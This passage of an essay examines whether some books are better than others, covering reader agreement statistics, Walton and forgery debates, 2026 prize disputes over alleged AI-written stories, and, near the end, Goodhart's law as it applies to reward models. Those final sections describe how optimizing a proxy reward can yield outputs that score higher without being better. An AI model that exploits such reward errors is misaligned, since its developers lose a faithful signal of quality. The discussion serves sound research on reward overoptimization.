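In *Are some books better than others?*, a short post that shares the paper's title, Rosenbusch calls it undeniable that an author can improve a book by fixing typos or spoil it by adding irrelevant material. Books can still account for little of the variance, partly because editors have already fixed the typos and cut much of the irrelevant material. Statisticians call this range restriction. Something will seem to matter less among the cases that remain after a filter removes most of its variation.

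Suppose that readers rate every novel manuscript that publishers receive in a year. After we remove differences in how generously readers rate, shared taste has a variance of 4 and everything else has a variance of 12, so two readers' ratings correlate at 4/16, or 0.25. Publishers then reject most of the manuscripts that nearly everyone dislikes. Among the published novels, the variance due to shared taste falls to 1 while the rest stays at 12, so the correlation falls to 1/13, or about 0.08. The readers' tastes haven't changed, but someone who studied only the published novels would think that they had much less in common.

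A set of very similar images exaggerates the share of private taste, so Leder and colleagues tested 125 paintings in advance and chose 100 that varied widely in how much people liked them and how pleasant they seemed. The figure of 75 per cent therefore depends partly on which paintings they chose, and it would probably have been lower if they had included paintings by children or works that almost everyone finds ugly. On Goodreads, people also choose which books they read. Someone who expects to hate romances rarely opens one, so many of each book's ratings come from people inclined to like it, which makes books' average ratings more alike.

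Published books therefore vary less in quality than texts in general. This supports the view that the passage about the uncle's ladder is worse than the passages about the coat, even if readers never agree on how to rank the coat passages. But range restriction gives no reason to expect a hidden consensus about published novels. A prize jury chooses from a shortlist of published novels, so the low correlation is the relevant one for its decision. Publishers also reject manuscripts for reasons such as a small market or an unknown author, so nobody knows how much of the variation in quality they remove.

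### A stable average and an unpredictable reader

Weak agreement between individuals is compatible with a very stable average. Imagine that two readers' ratings of the same books correlate at 0.1, roughly the figure for experienced Goodreads reviewers. We can treat each rating as the sum of a shared part, with a variance of 0.1, and an individual part, with a variance of 0.9. When we average k readers, the shared part stays the same and the individual parts tend to cancel, so that their variance falls to 0.9/k. The reliability of the average is the proportion of its variance that comes from the shared part. With r for the correlation between two readers, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

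reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For 100 readers, the reliability of the average rating is 10/10.9, or about 0.92. If another 100 readers from the same population rated the same books, their averages would correlate with the first group's at about 0.92. The same effect appears in the study by Leder and colleagues, where two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2 on average, but the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula also gives about 0.92 for groups of 47 or 48, which is about the number of women who followed each instruction.

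The average is good evidence for a publisher who wants to know how thousands of readers will respond as a group, but it is still a poor guide to any one person. A new reader's ratings would correlate with the average of the 100 at about 0.3, so the average would account for 9 per cent of the variance in hers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, she would prefer the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen books about 60 per cent of the time. Asking a million readers instead of 100 would barely raise that figure, because the rest of the variation in her ratings depends on what is peculiar to her. A reward model that gives each work a single score has the same limit.

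The formula estimates reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, but not validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. If all 100 readers judged the books by their covers, and their tastes in covers correlated at 0.1, their averages would be just as reliable, at 0.92, but would not measure the writing at all. A bias that readers share, such as a liking for ornate prose on a quick first reading, becomes part of the shared variance. If a second group of evaluators reproduces the first group's average ratings, a developer knows that the ratings are stable but still has to find out what they measure.

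### Literary, enjoyable and canonical novels

How far readers agree also depends on what researchers ask them. *Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* (Koolen, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dutch National Reader Survey, in which about 14,000 people rated recent novels from 1 to 7, once for how good they were overall and once for how literary they were. The researchers did not define "literary", but respondents agreed more than the researchers had expected about which novels were literary. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey's respondents agreed more about how literary the novels were than about how enjoyable they were.

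This may mean that readers can recognise merit even in books they don't enjoy, as Carroll does when he ranks William Golding above the horror novels that keep him awake. It may also mean that people use "literary" for a kind of book, and that they agree more easily on a book's kind than on its merit. The reasons respondents gave fit both explanations. They most often mentioned the text, including its style, structure and layers of meaning, but they also mentioned genre. A thriller or romance had little chance of a high rating for literary quality. Koolen and colleagues conclude that social factors and the text are hard to separate.

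Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020), in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, tried to separate them on a small scale. They gave 48 people 250-word extracts from eight of the novels, without the title or author and with the main characters' names cut to initials. The highest-scoring extract came from a novel ranked second of 401 in the survey, and the lowest-scoring came from the novel the survey ranked lowest of the eight. Most participants' rankings correlated with the survey's at above 0.4, although two thrillers did much better than they had in the survey. The result only suggests that readers can recognise some of what people call literary from a page of prose alone, because the test used just eight extracts, all from novels that the survey had placed in the middle or higher.

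The participants often noticed the same phrases but disagreed about their value. In one extract, a woman watching some children realizes that her jaws are moving and thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman". One person quoted this line to explain a rating of 6 out of 7, calling it surprising, and another quoted it to explain a rating of 1, complaining of a hodgepodge of old-fashioned words and modern imagery. These two disagreed about the same feature, whereas Moore says that people disagree mostly because they attend to different features of a work.

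Feldkamp and colleagues compared 14 possible proxies for literary quality across more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The proxies included prizes, university reading lists, the Norton anthologies, library holdings, translations and Goodreads ratings. They formed two loose clusters. In one, novels that many people rate highly on Goodreads also tend to be in many libraries. The other consists mainly of lists of classics. The same authors appear on university reading lists, in the Norton anthologies and in the Penguin Classics series, although academics, editors and a commercial publisher choose them for different purposes.

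Feldkamp and colleagues say that works favoured by experts tend to score lower on Goodreads, while works longlisted for prizes score higher, but the differences are small. Novels by authors in the Norton anthologies averaged 3.74 stars and those by authors on university reading lists 3.78, against 3.75 for all the novels in the collection. Novels longlisted for the Pulitzer Prize averaged 3.91, and those by winners of romance awards 4.09. Readers therefore rated the experts' favourites below prize novels but about the same as the average novel in the collection. The researchers counted every novel in the collection by an anthologised author, including minor works that no anthologist chose, which may have lowered the average for that group. The collection consists of novels that many libraries hold, so even its average novel had already been through a good deal of selection.

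When Goodreads users vote on which books are classics, they choose many of the same books as the academics, even though they don't give those books the highest ratings. Ordinary readers apparently distinguish between a book's importance and how much they like it, though they may also list *Ulysses* as a classic because they have heard it called one. The Center for Humanities Computing's *New Publication*, a note on this research, suggests speaking of literary qualities in the plural. The plural would suit an editor who admires the restraint of one coat passage and the imagery of the other.

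Averaging can also hide the difference between a dull book and a divisive one. A proxy that records only average ratings will rank a novel that everyone gives three stars equal to one that half its readers give one star and half give five. Aarhus University reports that about 30 per cent of some 2,000 novels with middling ratings count as important by other criteria, such as being classics or being taught. For books regarded as significant, disagreement increased with the number of people rating them. Anyone training a model also has to decide whether to average conflicting ratings at all.

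### When listeners can see each other's choices

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that readers' individual reactions are independent. If readers copy one another, an accidental preference can spread until it looks like shared taste. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with a music website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

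In every world where people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular than when people chose independently. The winners also varied more from world to world. In a second experiment, the researchers increased the influence by listing the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them at random over a grid, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Because the songs were the same and the listeners were assigned at random, knowing more about either could not have removed this unpredictability.

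Salganik and colleagues say that a song's success depended only partly on its "quality", by which they mean its share of downloads among people who chose independently. They acknowledge that this share reflects the participants' existing preferences as well as the song itself. They measured what one group of mostly young people liked when nobody influenced them. The experiment shows that a market can distort people's preferences, but it leaves open whether those preferences were any guide to merit.

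If only one of the eight worlds had existed, its most popular song would have looked like the obvious favourite. Two halves of its audience might have agreed closely about the song, giving high reliability, even if listeners in another world would have preferred a different one. Real readers are in this position, because literary history has happened only once and Goodreads shows people a book's average rating before they rate it. But the experiment only partly supports the sceptic. The best songs, by the researchers' measure, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while almost any result was possible for the rest. Hume similarly contrasted Milton and Ogilby, whom hardly anyone considers equals, with pairs of writers who are nearly equal.

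### Looking at Kinkade again

To find evidence of quality apart from familiarity, researchers can make people equally familiar with works that the researchers expect to differ in quality, but few have tried this. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) used landscapes by Kinkade and Millais to examine two interpretations of Cutting's finding that people came to prefer Impressionist paintings they had seen more often. People may grow to like whatever they see most, or repetition may matter only when the works are about equally good, as Cutting's paintings perhaps were.

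People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, and Meskin and colleagues argue from this that the effect of exposure depends partly on a work's value. If this held generally, researchers could look for quality without asking anyone to judge it, by tracking how people's liking for a work changed as they got to know it.

The evidence for Millais is less clear. In the University of Leeds account, Kieran says that people liked Millais's paintings more after exposure. In their own blog post, the researchers report that liking fell for Kinkade but not for Millais, which is a weaker result than if liking for the two had moved in opposite directions. Meskin also describes the main finding cautiously in *Bad Art*, as evidence that exposure to bad art "may decrease liking for it". Kinkade's cottages and glowing windows closely resemble one another, so viewers could have become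 bored. Replying that quickly becoming boring is part of what makes a painting bad would assume a standard of quality that the experiment was supposed to test.

The researchers met the same problem when they looked for more bad paintings. They considered using the work of Armen Eloyan, whose crude handling of paint had drawn comment from critics, but they found some of his pictures smart or funny and began to like them. Meskin and colleagues reasoned that if the paintings had been bad, they would have come to like them less, so they dropped him from their follow-up experiments. They may have been right about Eloyan, but if researchers count a painting as bad only when people come to like it less, they cannot then test whether bad paintings have that effect. A stronger experiment would use many artists, fix the list of good and bad works beforehand, and keep every work on it whatever the results.

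Even a clear result would not show that quality is independent of all judges. Hume included repeated, attentive viewing among the conditions for a sound verdict, so anyone who thinks quality consists in qualified judges' responses would also expect liking to change with exposure. A sceptic could explain the result as a fact about human attention, which some pictures hold longer than others.

### What each view predicts

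Neither the high agreement about faces nor the low agreement about books settles whether creative quality is a fact. People can agree without there being an independent fact to agree about. Nearly everyone finds the smell of rotting meat disgusting, for example, but that is because human noses and stomachs are alike, and vultures that don't share our disgust aren't mistaken. People can also disagree about matters of fact, as geologists did for decades about whether the continents move. The philosophical views do, however, give different reasons to expect agreement.

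Realism alone implies nothing about ratings, because quality might exist without anyone being able to detect it. A realist who thinks people often do detect it should expect their ratings to converge as they gain experience and read more carefully, even if they learned to read in different traditions. She can dismiss disagreement among casual Goodreads users as noise or inattention, but persistent disagreement among highly experienced readers from different backgrounds would be harder to dismiss if each reader gave the same ratings when asked again.

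Someone who thinks that quality consists in qualified judges' responses would also expect more agreement among people with the right traits, but can accept that some disagreement will remain. If such judges disagreed about nearly everything, the view would still be coherent, but it would imply that few works are better than others. The higher agreement among experienced Goodreads reviewers fits both this view and the realist's. It supports them only weakly, because writing six reviews falls far short of the practice and comparison Hume required, and frequent reviewers may have learned their opinions from one another.

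Those who deny that there is a shared fact about quality can accept any amount of agreement. They would expect judges to agree more when they have similar bodies, similar schooling or contact with each other. The results on faces and the Music Lab experiment fit this expectation, although a realist can also accept that biology and imitation produce some of the agreement.

An experiment could train several groups of readers in isolation from one another, like the separate worlds of Music Lab. Each group would spend years reading widely and rereading closely, without learning what critics admire. If each group developed its own favourites, we would have reason to think that experienced readers agree mainly because they influence one another. If the groups came to favour the same works, influence between them could not explain it. But a realist and a follower of Hume would both expect that result,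 and no further ratings could decide between them. A sceptic could attribute the agreement to human nature, but would then have to explain why a standard that careful readers reach independently should not count as a standard of quality.

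## Whether a work's origin counts towards its quality

Van Cranenburgh and Koolen removed the titles and authors' names from their extracts so that people would judge only the prose. That makes sense if a work's quality depends only on its words. Many philosophers think quality also depends on the work's origin, meaning who made it, when and how. If they are right, one text could be better than another with exactly the same words.

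### Pierre Menard

Jorge Luis Borges imagined identical passages by two different authors in his 1939 story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*". Menard, a fictional French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to arrive at the words of *Don Quixote* through his own efforts, without copying them, and completes two chapters and part of a third. The narrator, who admires Menard, compares a phrase in both texts that calls history the mother of truth. He reads Cervantes's phrase as only rhetorical praise of history, but in the version by Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, he finds the astonishing idea that history produces truth instead of recording it. He also finds Menard's style archaic and affected, whereas Cervantes handled the ordinary Spanish of his time with ease.

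Arthur Danto and some other philosophers conclude that the two men wrote different works. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin replied in 1988 that Menard had merely produced another copy of Cervantes's text. They saw one work with two interpretations, because anyone can read either idea about history into either copy. This reply is less convincing about style, because whether prose is natural or affected depends on how people wrote when it was written, and the same work can hardly be both.

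Suppose one writer published the plain passage about the coat in 1850, when her contemporaries wrote far more elaborately. Another publishes the same words today, after decades of short stories about dead parents' belongings. The first work seems daring and the second conventional. Someone who thinks only the text counts can attribute the daring to the writer rather than the passage. Gorodeisky, who counts daring towards a work's value, would have to disagree.

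### Walton's categories

In "Categories of Art" (1970), Kendall Walton explained how origin could affect the qualities people perceive in a work. We perceive a work as belonging to a category, such as painting or sonnet. A feature is standard for a category if works in it normally have that feature, variable if they differ in it, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify a work from the category. Flatness is standard for paintings, so viewers of a portrait don't conclude that the sitter was flat.

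Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. All have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces stick out from the wall, some in jagged peaks and others in gentle ripples. People there would see Picasso's canvas as a flat guernica, and they would notice its flatness while taking its figures for granted. The painting looks violent and dynamic to us, but Walton thinks it would strike them as cold and lifeless, or perhaps serene.

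Walton thinks only one of the two societies is right. Painting is the correct category for Picasso's canvas, so the canvas really is violent. Several considerations help to make a category correct: the work has many of its standard features, the work seems better when people perceive it that way, the artist intended them to, and the category was established in the artist's society. The last two are facts about origin that nobody could discover by examining the canvas. If Walton is right, a poem's words alone do not determine its character, because readers also need to know what kind of poem it is.

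Under his argument, origin matters only when it affects the work's category. A sonnet belongs to the same category whether the poet spent a day on it or a year. It is unclear whether a short story by a language model belongs to a different category from one by a person, since the model's users usually intend readers to take it as an ordinary short story.

### Forgery

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of a painting of Christ at Emmaus, which he considered Vermeer's masterpiece. A museum in Rotterdam bought it. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it himself. People then stopped admiring the painting, which is puzzling because the canvas had not changed.

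Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that a forgery can be as beautiful as people thought it was but lacks originality. Vermeer achieved something by painting as he did in the seventeenth century, and the forger van Meegeren could not achieve the same thing by painting that way in the twentieth. Denis Dutton went further in 1979, arguing that an achievement is part of what we admire in any work of art. A recording of a pianist may thrill us with its speed until we learn that an engineer sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same as before, but the pianist never gave the performance we admired.

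Goodman had offered another explanation in *Languages of Art* (1968). When a viewer who can't tell an original from a forgery today finds out which is which, she learns that there may be a difference she could train herself to see. After experts separated the van Meegerens from the Vermeers, even lay people found them fairly easy to tell apart. This argument doesn't apply to the Menard case, because two copies of the same text contain no hidden differences.

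### The case for the text alone

William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is not a standard for judging a poem. A successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and if he failed, a diary explaining his intention does not improve the poem. Knowing who wrote a work can also bias people's judgment, since they make allowances for famous names and dismiss unknown ones. Hume asked judges to set aside their friendships for a similar reason.

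This view is strongest when the fact about the author is her fame or nationality, and weaker when the fact affects what the words mean. A reader who doesn't know when a poem was written, for example, may misunderstand it. A more defensible version holds that quality depends on the words as informed readers of that kind of writing would understand them, and on nothing else about their origin. This version is compatible with most of what Walton says, but it implies that a good short story would be no worse if a machine had written it.

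Even people who say they hold this view do not always act on it. In October 2026 three French entrepreneurs launched the Prix Pascal for fiction written with AI, announcing that "only the work itself matters" (The Straits Times, *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’*, 2026). But entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process to prove that a machine did the writing, according to *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* (Dancey-Downs, 2026).

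### Three prize disputes in 2026

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose judges read entries without the authors' names. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The judges praised its "voice of restraint and quiet authority" and its "precise yet richly evocative" language, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Readers then alleged that AI had written the story, citing its style and a detector called Pangram.

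The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, responded in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that all the shortlisted writers had told it they used no AI. On 22 June its director-general, Farook, announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation had examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir then won the overall prize, and the chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called the story "poetic and deeply moving" (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). *Granta* had already decided on 19 June to end its outside publishing partnerships (UnHerd, 2026).

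In June the British edition of *Harper's Bazaar* gave its short story prize to "Back and Forth", published under the name Kavyta Kay. One of the judges, the novelist Ruth Ozeki, said it evoked "two cultures and two opposing sets of human values". Readers soon reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged the whole story. Harayda (2026), in *Letter from a Reader 7.7.26*, wrote that none of the judges appeared to have commented publicly on the allegation, and UnHerd noted in early July that the magazine had issued no statement. At that point the allegation rested on the detector's result and critics' opinions of the prose.

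Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October with "The Blue Fighter". Days later Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of the story as AI-generated. The only part not flagged was an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, 2026). "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter," Kundizeza replied (BBC, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026). In November the prize's trustees announced that the award stood. An independent forensic investigator had analysed four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of work, and the review found no evidence of generative AI (Caine Prize, *Press*).

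Both completed reviews in these disputes cleared the writers, and Doughty repeated her praise after the allegations. The harshest verdicts came mainly from readers who had not praised the stories earlier. The disputes are therefore not cases of experts who praised a story and then changed their minds on learning that a machine wrote it.

Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a case in which nobody disputes that AI generated the story. In 2023 the organiser of a Chinese science fiction competition invited Shen Yang to enter a story that AI had generated over 66 rounds of prompting, and hid its origin from the judges. They gave it a second prize, but 18 stories shared that prize and 90 of roughly 200 entries won something, so the judges may have thought it merely competent.

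### How far a detector's score is evidence

A detector estimates where a text came from, not how good it is. How strongly a flag should count as evidence of AI authorship depends on how often the detector flags human texts as well as AI texts. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 10,000 stories and the detector flags 95 per cent of those, or 475. If it also flags one in 1,000 of the human stories, that adds about ten, and 98 per cent of the flagged stories are by AI. If the human stories are of a kind that it flags one time in 50, that adds 190, and only 71 per cent of the flagged stories are by AI.

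Some evidence suggests that Pangram's error rate is low. *The Atlantic* told NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous Caine winners as human (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). But 25 stories are too few to establish a very low rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 11 per cent of such stories would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them. NPR adds that a 2023 study found many detectors biased against non-native English, whereas most studies of Pangram, which came later, have found no such errors. Even an unbiased detector could harm some authors more than others if critics mostly test those authors' stories, and all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were non-white.

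*Granta*'s own check was much weaker. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the magazine asked Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, whether AI had generated Nazir's story.

Drafts and interviews are separate evidence and can outweigh a flag. Someone could retype a generated story over several days to create a false history, but the Caine review also considered several drafts and correspondence with the poet who inspired the story, which would be harder to fake. The reviews do not prove that no AI was involved, but they make it unreasonable to treat Nazir's or Kundizeza's story as a known example of machine writing. Evidence about the writing process can also count against an author. After the novelist Thélyson Orélien denied using AI, his Canadian publisher said it had confirmed that he did, reportedly from data in his working documents, though it didn't know how much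 he had used it.

### Experiments with author labels

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about real authors by giving different readers the same text with different labels. In an influential early study from 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used poems from ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. In their first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had generated in that poet's style. They identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than by guessing.

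In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as how beautiful or moving they were. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reanalyses the data, explains that 230 of the participants were told nothing about authorship. The researchers told the others either that a named poet had written each poem or that an AI program had. People gave poems lower ratings when they believed an AI had written them, yet on average they rated the poems actually written by AI above the human ones. Porter and Machery suggested that people who seldom read poetry prefer simple poems and mistake difficulty for a machine's incoherence. The effect of the label is hard to interpret, because the human label also named a famous poet.

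*The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many different ways, with versions by GPT-4. The 556 participants saw the passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Labelling a passage as human-written gave it an advantage of 13.7 percentage points among the participants and 34.3 points among 13 AI models that judged the same passages.

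By contrast, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings of short fiction. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled human, 4.52 for those labelled AI and 4.37 for those without a label. The study had only about 250 participants. If the groups were of similar size, these results would be compatible with a true difference of half a point between the human and AI labels. Any penalty for the AI label was probably modest, but the study does not rule one out.

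Studies that ask readers to guess the author are harder to interpret than studies that assign labels. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers liked AI poems more than human ones, with averages of 2.0 and 1.4, but gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI. This may be prejudice, or readers may have disliked a poem first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* examines the participants in Porter and Machery's study who were told nothing about authorship, partly because they rated each poem before guessing its source.

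Even if labelling a work's origin greatly changed how readers judged it, that would not show that the readers were biased. Anyone who thinks origin counts towards quality can say that readers responded sensibly to what the researchers told them, and were mistaken only when the label was false.

### A dilemma for blind ratings

If origin counts towards quality, ratings of anonymous texts miss part of what they are meant to measure, because the raters do not know who or what wrote them. Adding more raters would not help, because they would lack the same information. If origin does not count, and a reader admires a story but then thinks less of it solely because a machine wrote it, her lower opinion is not about its quality, even if she says it is. Defining quality as what qualified judges would approve does not settle whether origin counts, because the definition still has to specify whether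 those judges know who wrote the work.

The question is easier if we separate the quality of a story from the achievement of writing it. A reader who learns that a moving story about a father came from a model may reasonably stop admiring its supposed author, feel deceived, and want any prize it won to go to someone else. She can do all this and still think the story is just as good. The organisers of a prize for writers can therefore exclude machine-written entries without making any claim about their quality.

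Dutton would object that we cannot separate a work from the achievement of making it. He seems right about piano performances, but less clearly so about fiction, because readers often enjoy a novel without knowing whether its author struggled over it. Origin still matters when readers need it to understand the words, for example to recognize a passage as parody. Blind raters should get that information, and a brief note on the date and kind of writing would usually provide it without naming the author.

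### Did the allegations reveal faults in the prose?

A reader may also change her verdict because the allegation made her look more closely. The New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) argues that the real problem with "The Serpent in the Grove" is that, whoever wrote it, it reads as if AI had generated it, with wooden rhetoric and "tin-eared similes". If this is right, the judges misjudged the text, and learning that Nazir wrote every word should not improve anyone's opinion of it. Van Meegeren's forgeries are a precedent, because the features that now distinguish them from Vermeers were always visible.

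The judges may have had too little time to notice such faults. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, points out that first readers for prizes must get through hundreds of stories quickly, which favours stories whose scope is clear almost at once. The Commonwealth prize received more than 7,800 entries, but at least seven people read each winning story over several rounds.

But an allegation can also make readers see faults that are not there. One much-mocked sentence in Nazir's story describes a woman who "had the kind of walking that made benches become men". A reader who trusts the author may take this as a strange joke about the men who sit and watch her, while one who suspects a chatbot may find it meaningless. Repeating Islands' *Commonwealth short story winner accused of using AI* (2026) reports criticisms of both the text and its origin by Kevin Jared Hosein, a former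 winner of the prize. He said that none of Nazir's metaphors served the characters or the narrative, which anyone can check against the text. He also said that AI-assisted writing lacks intention behind its strangeness, which depends on how the author worked.

*The human-authorship halo* gives some reason to distrust the faults people find in a work after learning who wrote it. Its evaluators praised a feature under one authorship label and criticised the same feature under the other, so at least one of those reactions must have come from the label rather than from closer reading.

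An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would have everyone read a set of stories twice, some by people and some by AI. Before the second reading, they would tell a third of the readers that a person wrote the stories, tell another third that an AI did, and tell the rest nothing. If all three groups lowered their ratings equally, rereading would explain the change. If only the readers told about an AI lowered theirs, the researchers could show the sentences those readers criticised to new readers who knew nothing about the label. If the new readers found the same faults, suspicion would have helped the earlier readers to read better. If they found none, the label probably created the faults.

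## Why stylistic conventions track quality and then stop

Commonwealth prize judges admired the evocative language of "The Serpent in the Grove", but other readers took its similes as a sign that a chatbot had written it. Striking figurative language used to be fairly good evidence of a writer's skill, but it now seems to be weaker evidence.

### What a striking metaphor is evidence of

A prize reader with hundreds of stories to get through cannot check every plot for holes, but she can spot a striking metaphor in seconds. Skilled writers produce good metaphors fairly often, while unskilled writers tend to avoid them because a failed one is embarrassing. If skilled writers wrote 200 of 1,000 stories, and 60 per cent of those open with a striking metaphor, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, then 120 stories by skilled writers and 80 by the others open this way. A story with such an opening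 therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being by a skilled writer, compared with 20 per cent for a story picked at random.

A metaphor in a story's first paragraph can be good evidence of quality even if it adds nothing to the story, because the skill needed to write it also helps with things that take longer to judge, such as an ending that follows from the beginning. If an unskilled writer learns to add a metaphor, her ending doesn't improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

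The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, when he remarked that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A preference for metaphors can go wrong in all four ways, but some of them do much more damage than others.

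### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose an editor's score for each story equals its quality plus noise, such as the effect of her mood when she read it. Suppose also that the noise is independent of quality and has the same distribution, and that scores, quality and noise are all measured from their averages. If a story scores 6, its quality and noise are equally likely to be the larger part, so each contributes 3 on average. On average, then, half of any gain in score comes from quality and half from noise.

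If both parts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 10 stories has an average quality of 1.1, the best-scoring of 100 has 1.8, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has 2.3. An editor who could see quality directly would get averages of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of stories she reads helps her less than the last, but it doesn't make her choice worse.

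This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional type, which they say no one can avoid when using an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest type to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. The editor should expect a story that scores 6 to be worth 3.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula for bell curves. If quality has variance a, the noise has variance b and their covariance is c, the average quality of works that score above a very high threshold m is approximately

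m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2. They also prove that as the threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among the works above it approaches zero, even though their average quality keeps rising. In the editor's case, the correlation is 0.71 over all stories, but only about 0.26 among the one in 740 that score more than three standard deviations above average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. If an editor's scores hardly distinguish between the stories on her shortlist, that does not mean choosing by score did any harm.

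Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose software measures quality perfectly, except that a random fault adds 20 points to the score of about one story in 1,000. Among 100 stories a faulty score is unlikely, and the top-scoring story has an average quality of about 2.3. Among 1,000 stories there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one faulty score, so the wider search lowers the winner's average quality to about 1.4.

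Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of optimizing a reward in preference-based training depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty for drifting from the original model makes the best-scoring model arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, but warned that the errors in future sources of reward might not be.

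Which works receive the errors also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go mostly to the worst works, so average quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Ornate prose would fit this case if the writers with the least to say used the most images, but that is a conjecture.

### More metaphors than anyone has rated

A proxy can also fail when the ratings contain no noise. Suppose a page with d metaphors has quality 6d − d². Evaluators rate only pages with up to three metaphors, because few writers use more, and their ratings are exactly right. A developer fits a straight line to these ratings by least squares and gets 1 + 3d.

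| Metaphors per page | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | −40 |
| Prediction of the line | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 19 | 31 |

On the pages that the evaluators read, the line is within a point of the true quality and accounts for 92 per cent of its variation. But a model trained to maximise the line's prediction would keep adding metaphors. At six per page, the writing would be no better than with none, and at ten, the predicted quality would be 31 and the true quality −40.

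A few ratings of pages with six or ten metaphors would have helped. The existing ratings cover only pages with up to three, so they don't show whether quality falls after that or levels off at 9, and choosing a better curve without more data is partly guesswork. Adding evaluators would not have helped, because the ratings contained no errors.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this type extremal and divide it in two. In the first kind, the relationship is the same everywhere but the developer has learned too simple a version of it, as with the straight line. In the second, the relationship itself changes, and their example is instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Prose may have a similar limit, perhaps a density of figures above which a reader can no longer tell what is literally happening in the story. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure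 to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model gives some protection by keeping the output close to familiar kinds of text.

### Wear

A device can lose its force even if every story uses it in moderation. Suppose an opening metaphor adds 4 points to a story when one story in ten has one, and a point less for each further tenth of stories that adopt it. When half of all stories open this way, the metaphor adds nothing, and when 80 per cent do, it takes away 3 points. The early ratings were correct, and so was the advice that one more writer would gain by using the metaphor, but this didn't mean that every writer would gain if they all used it.

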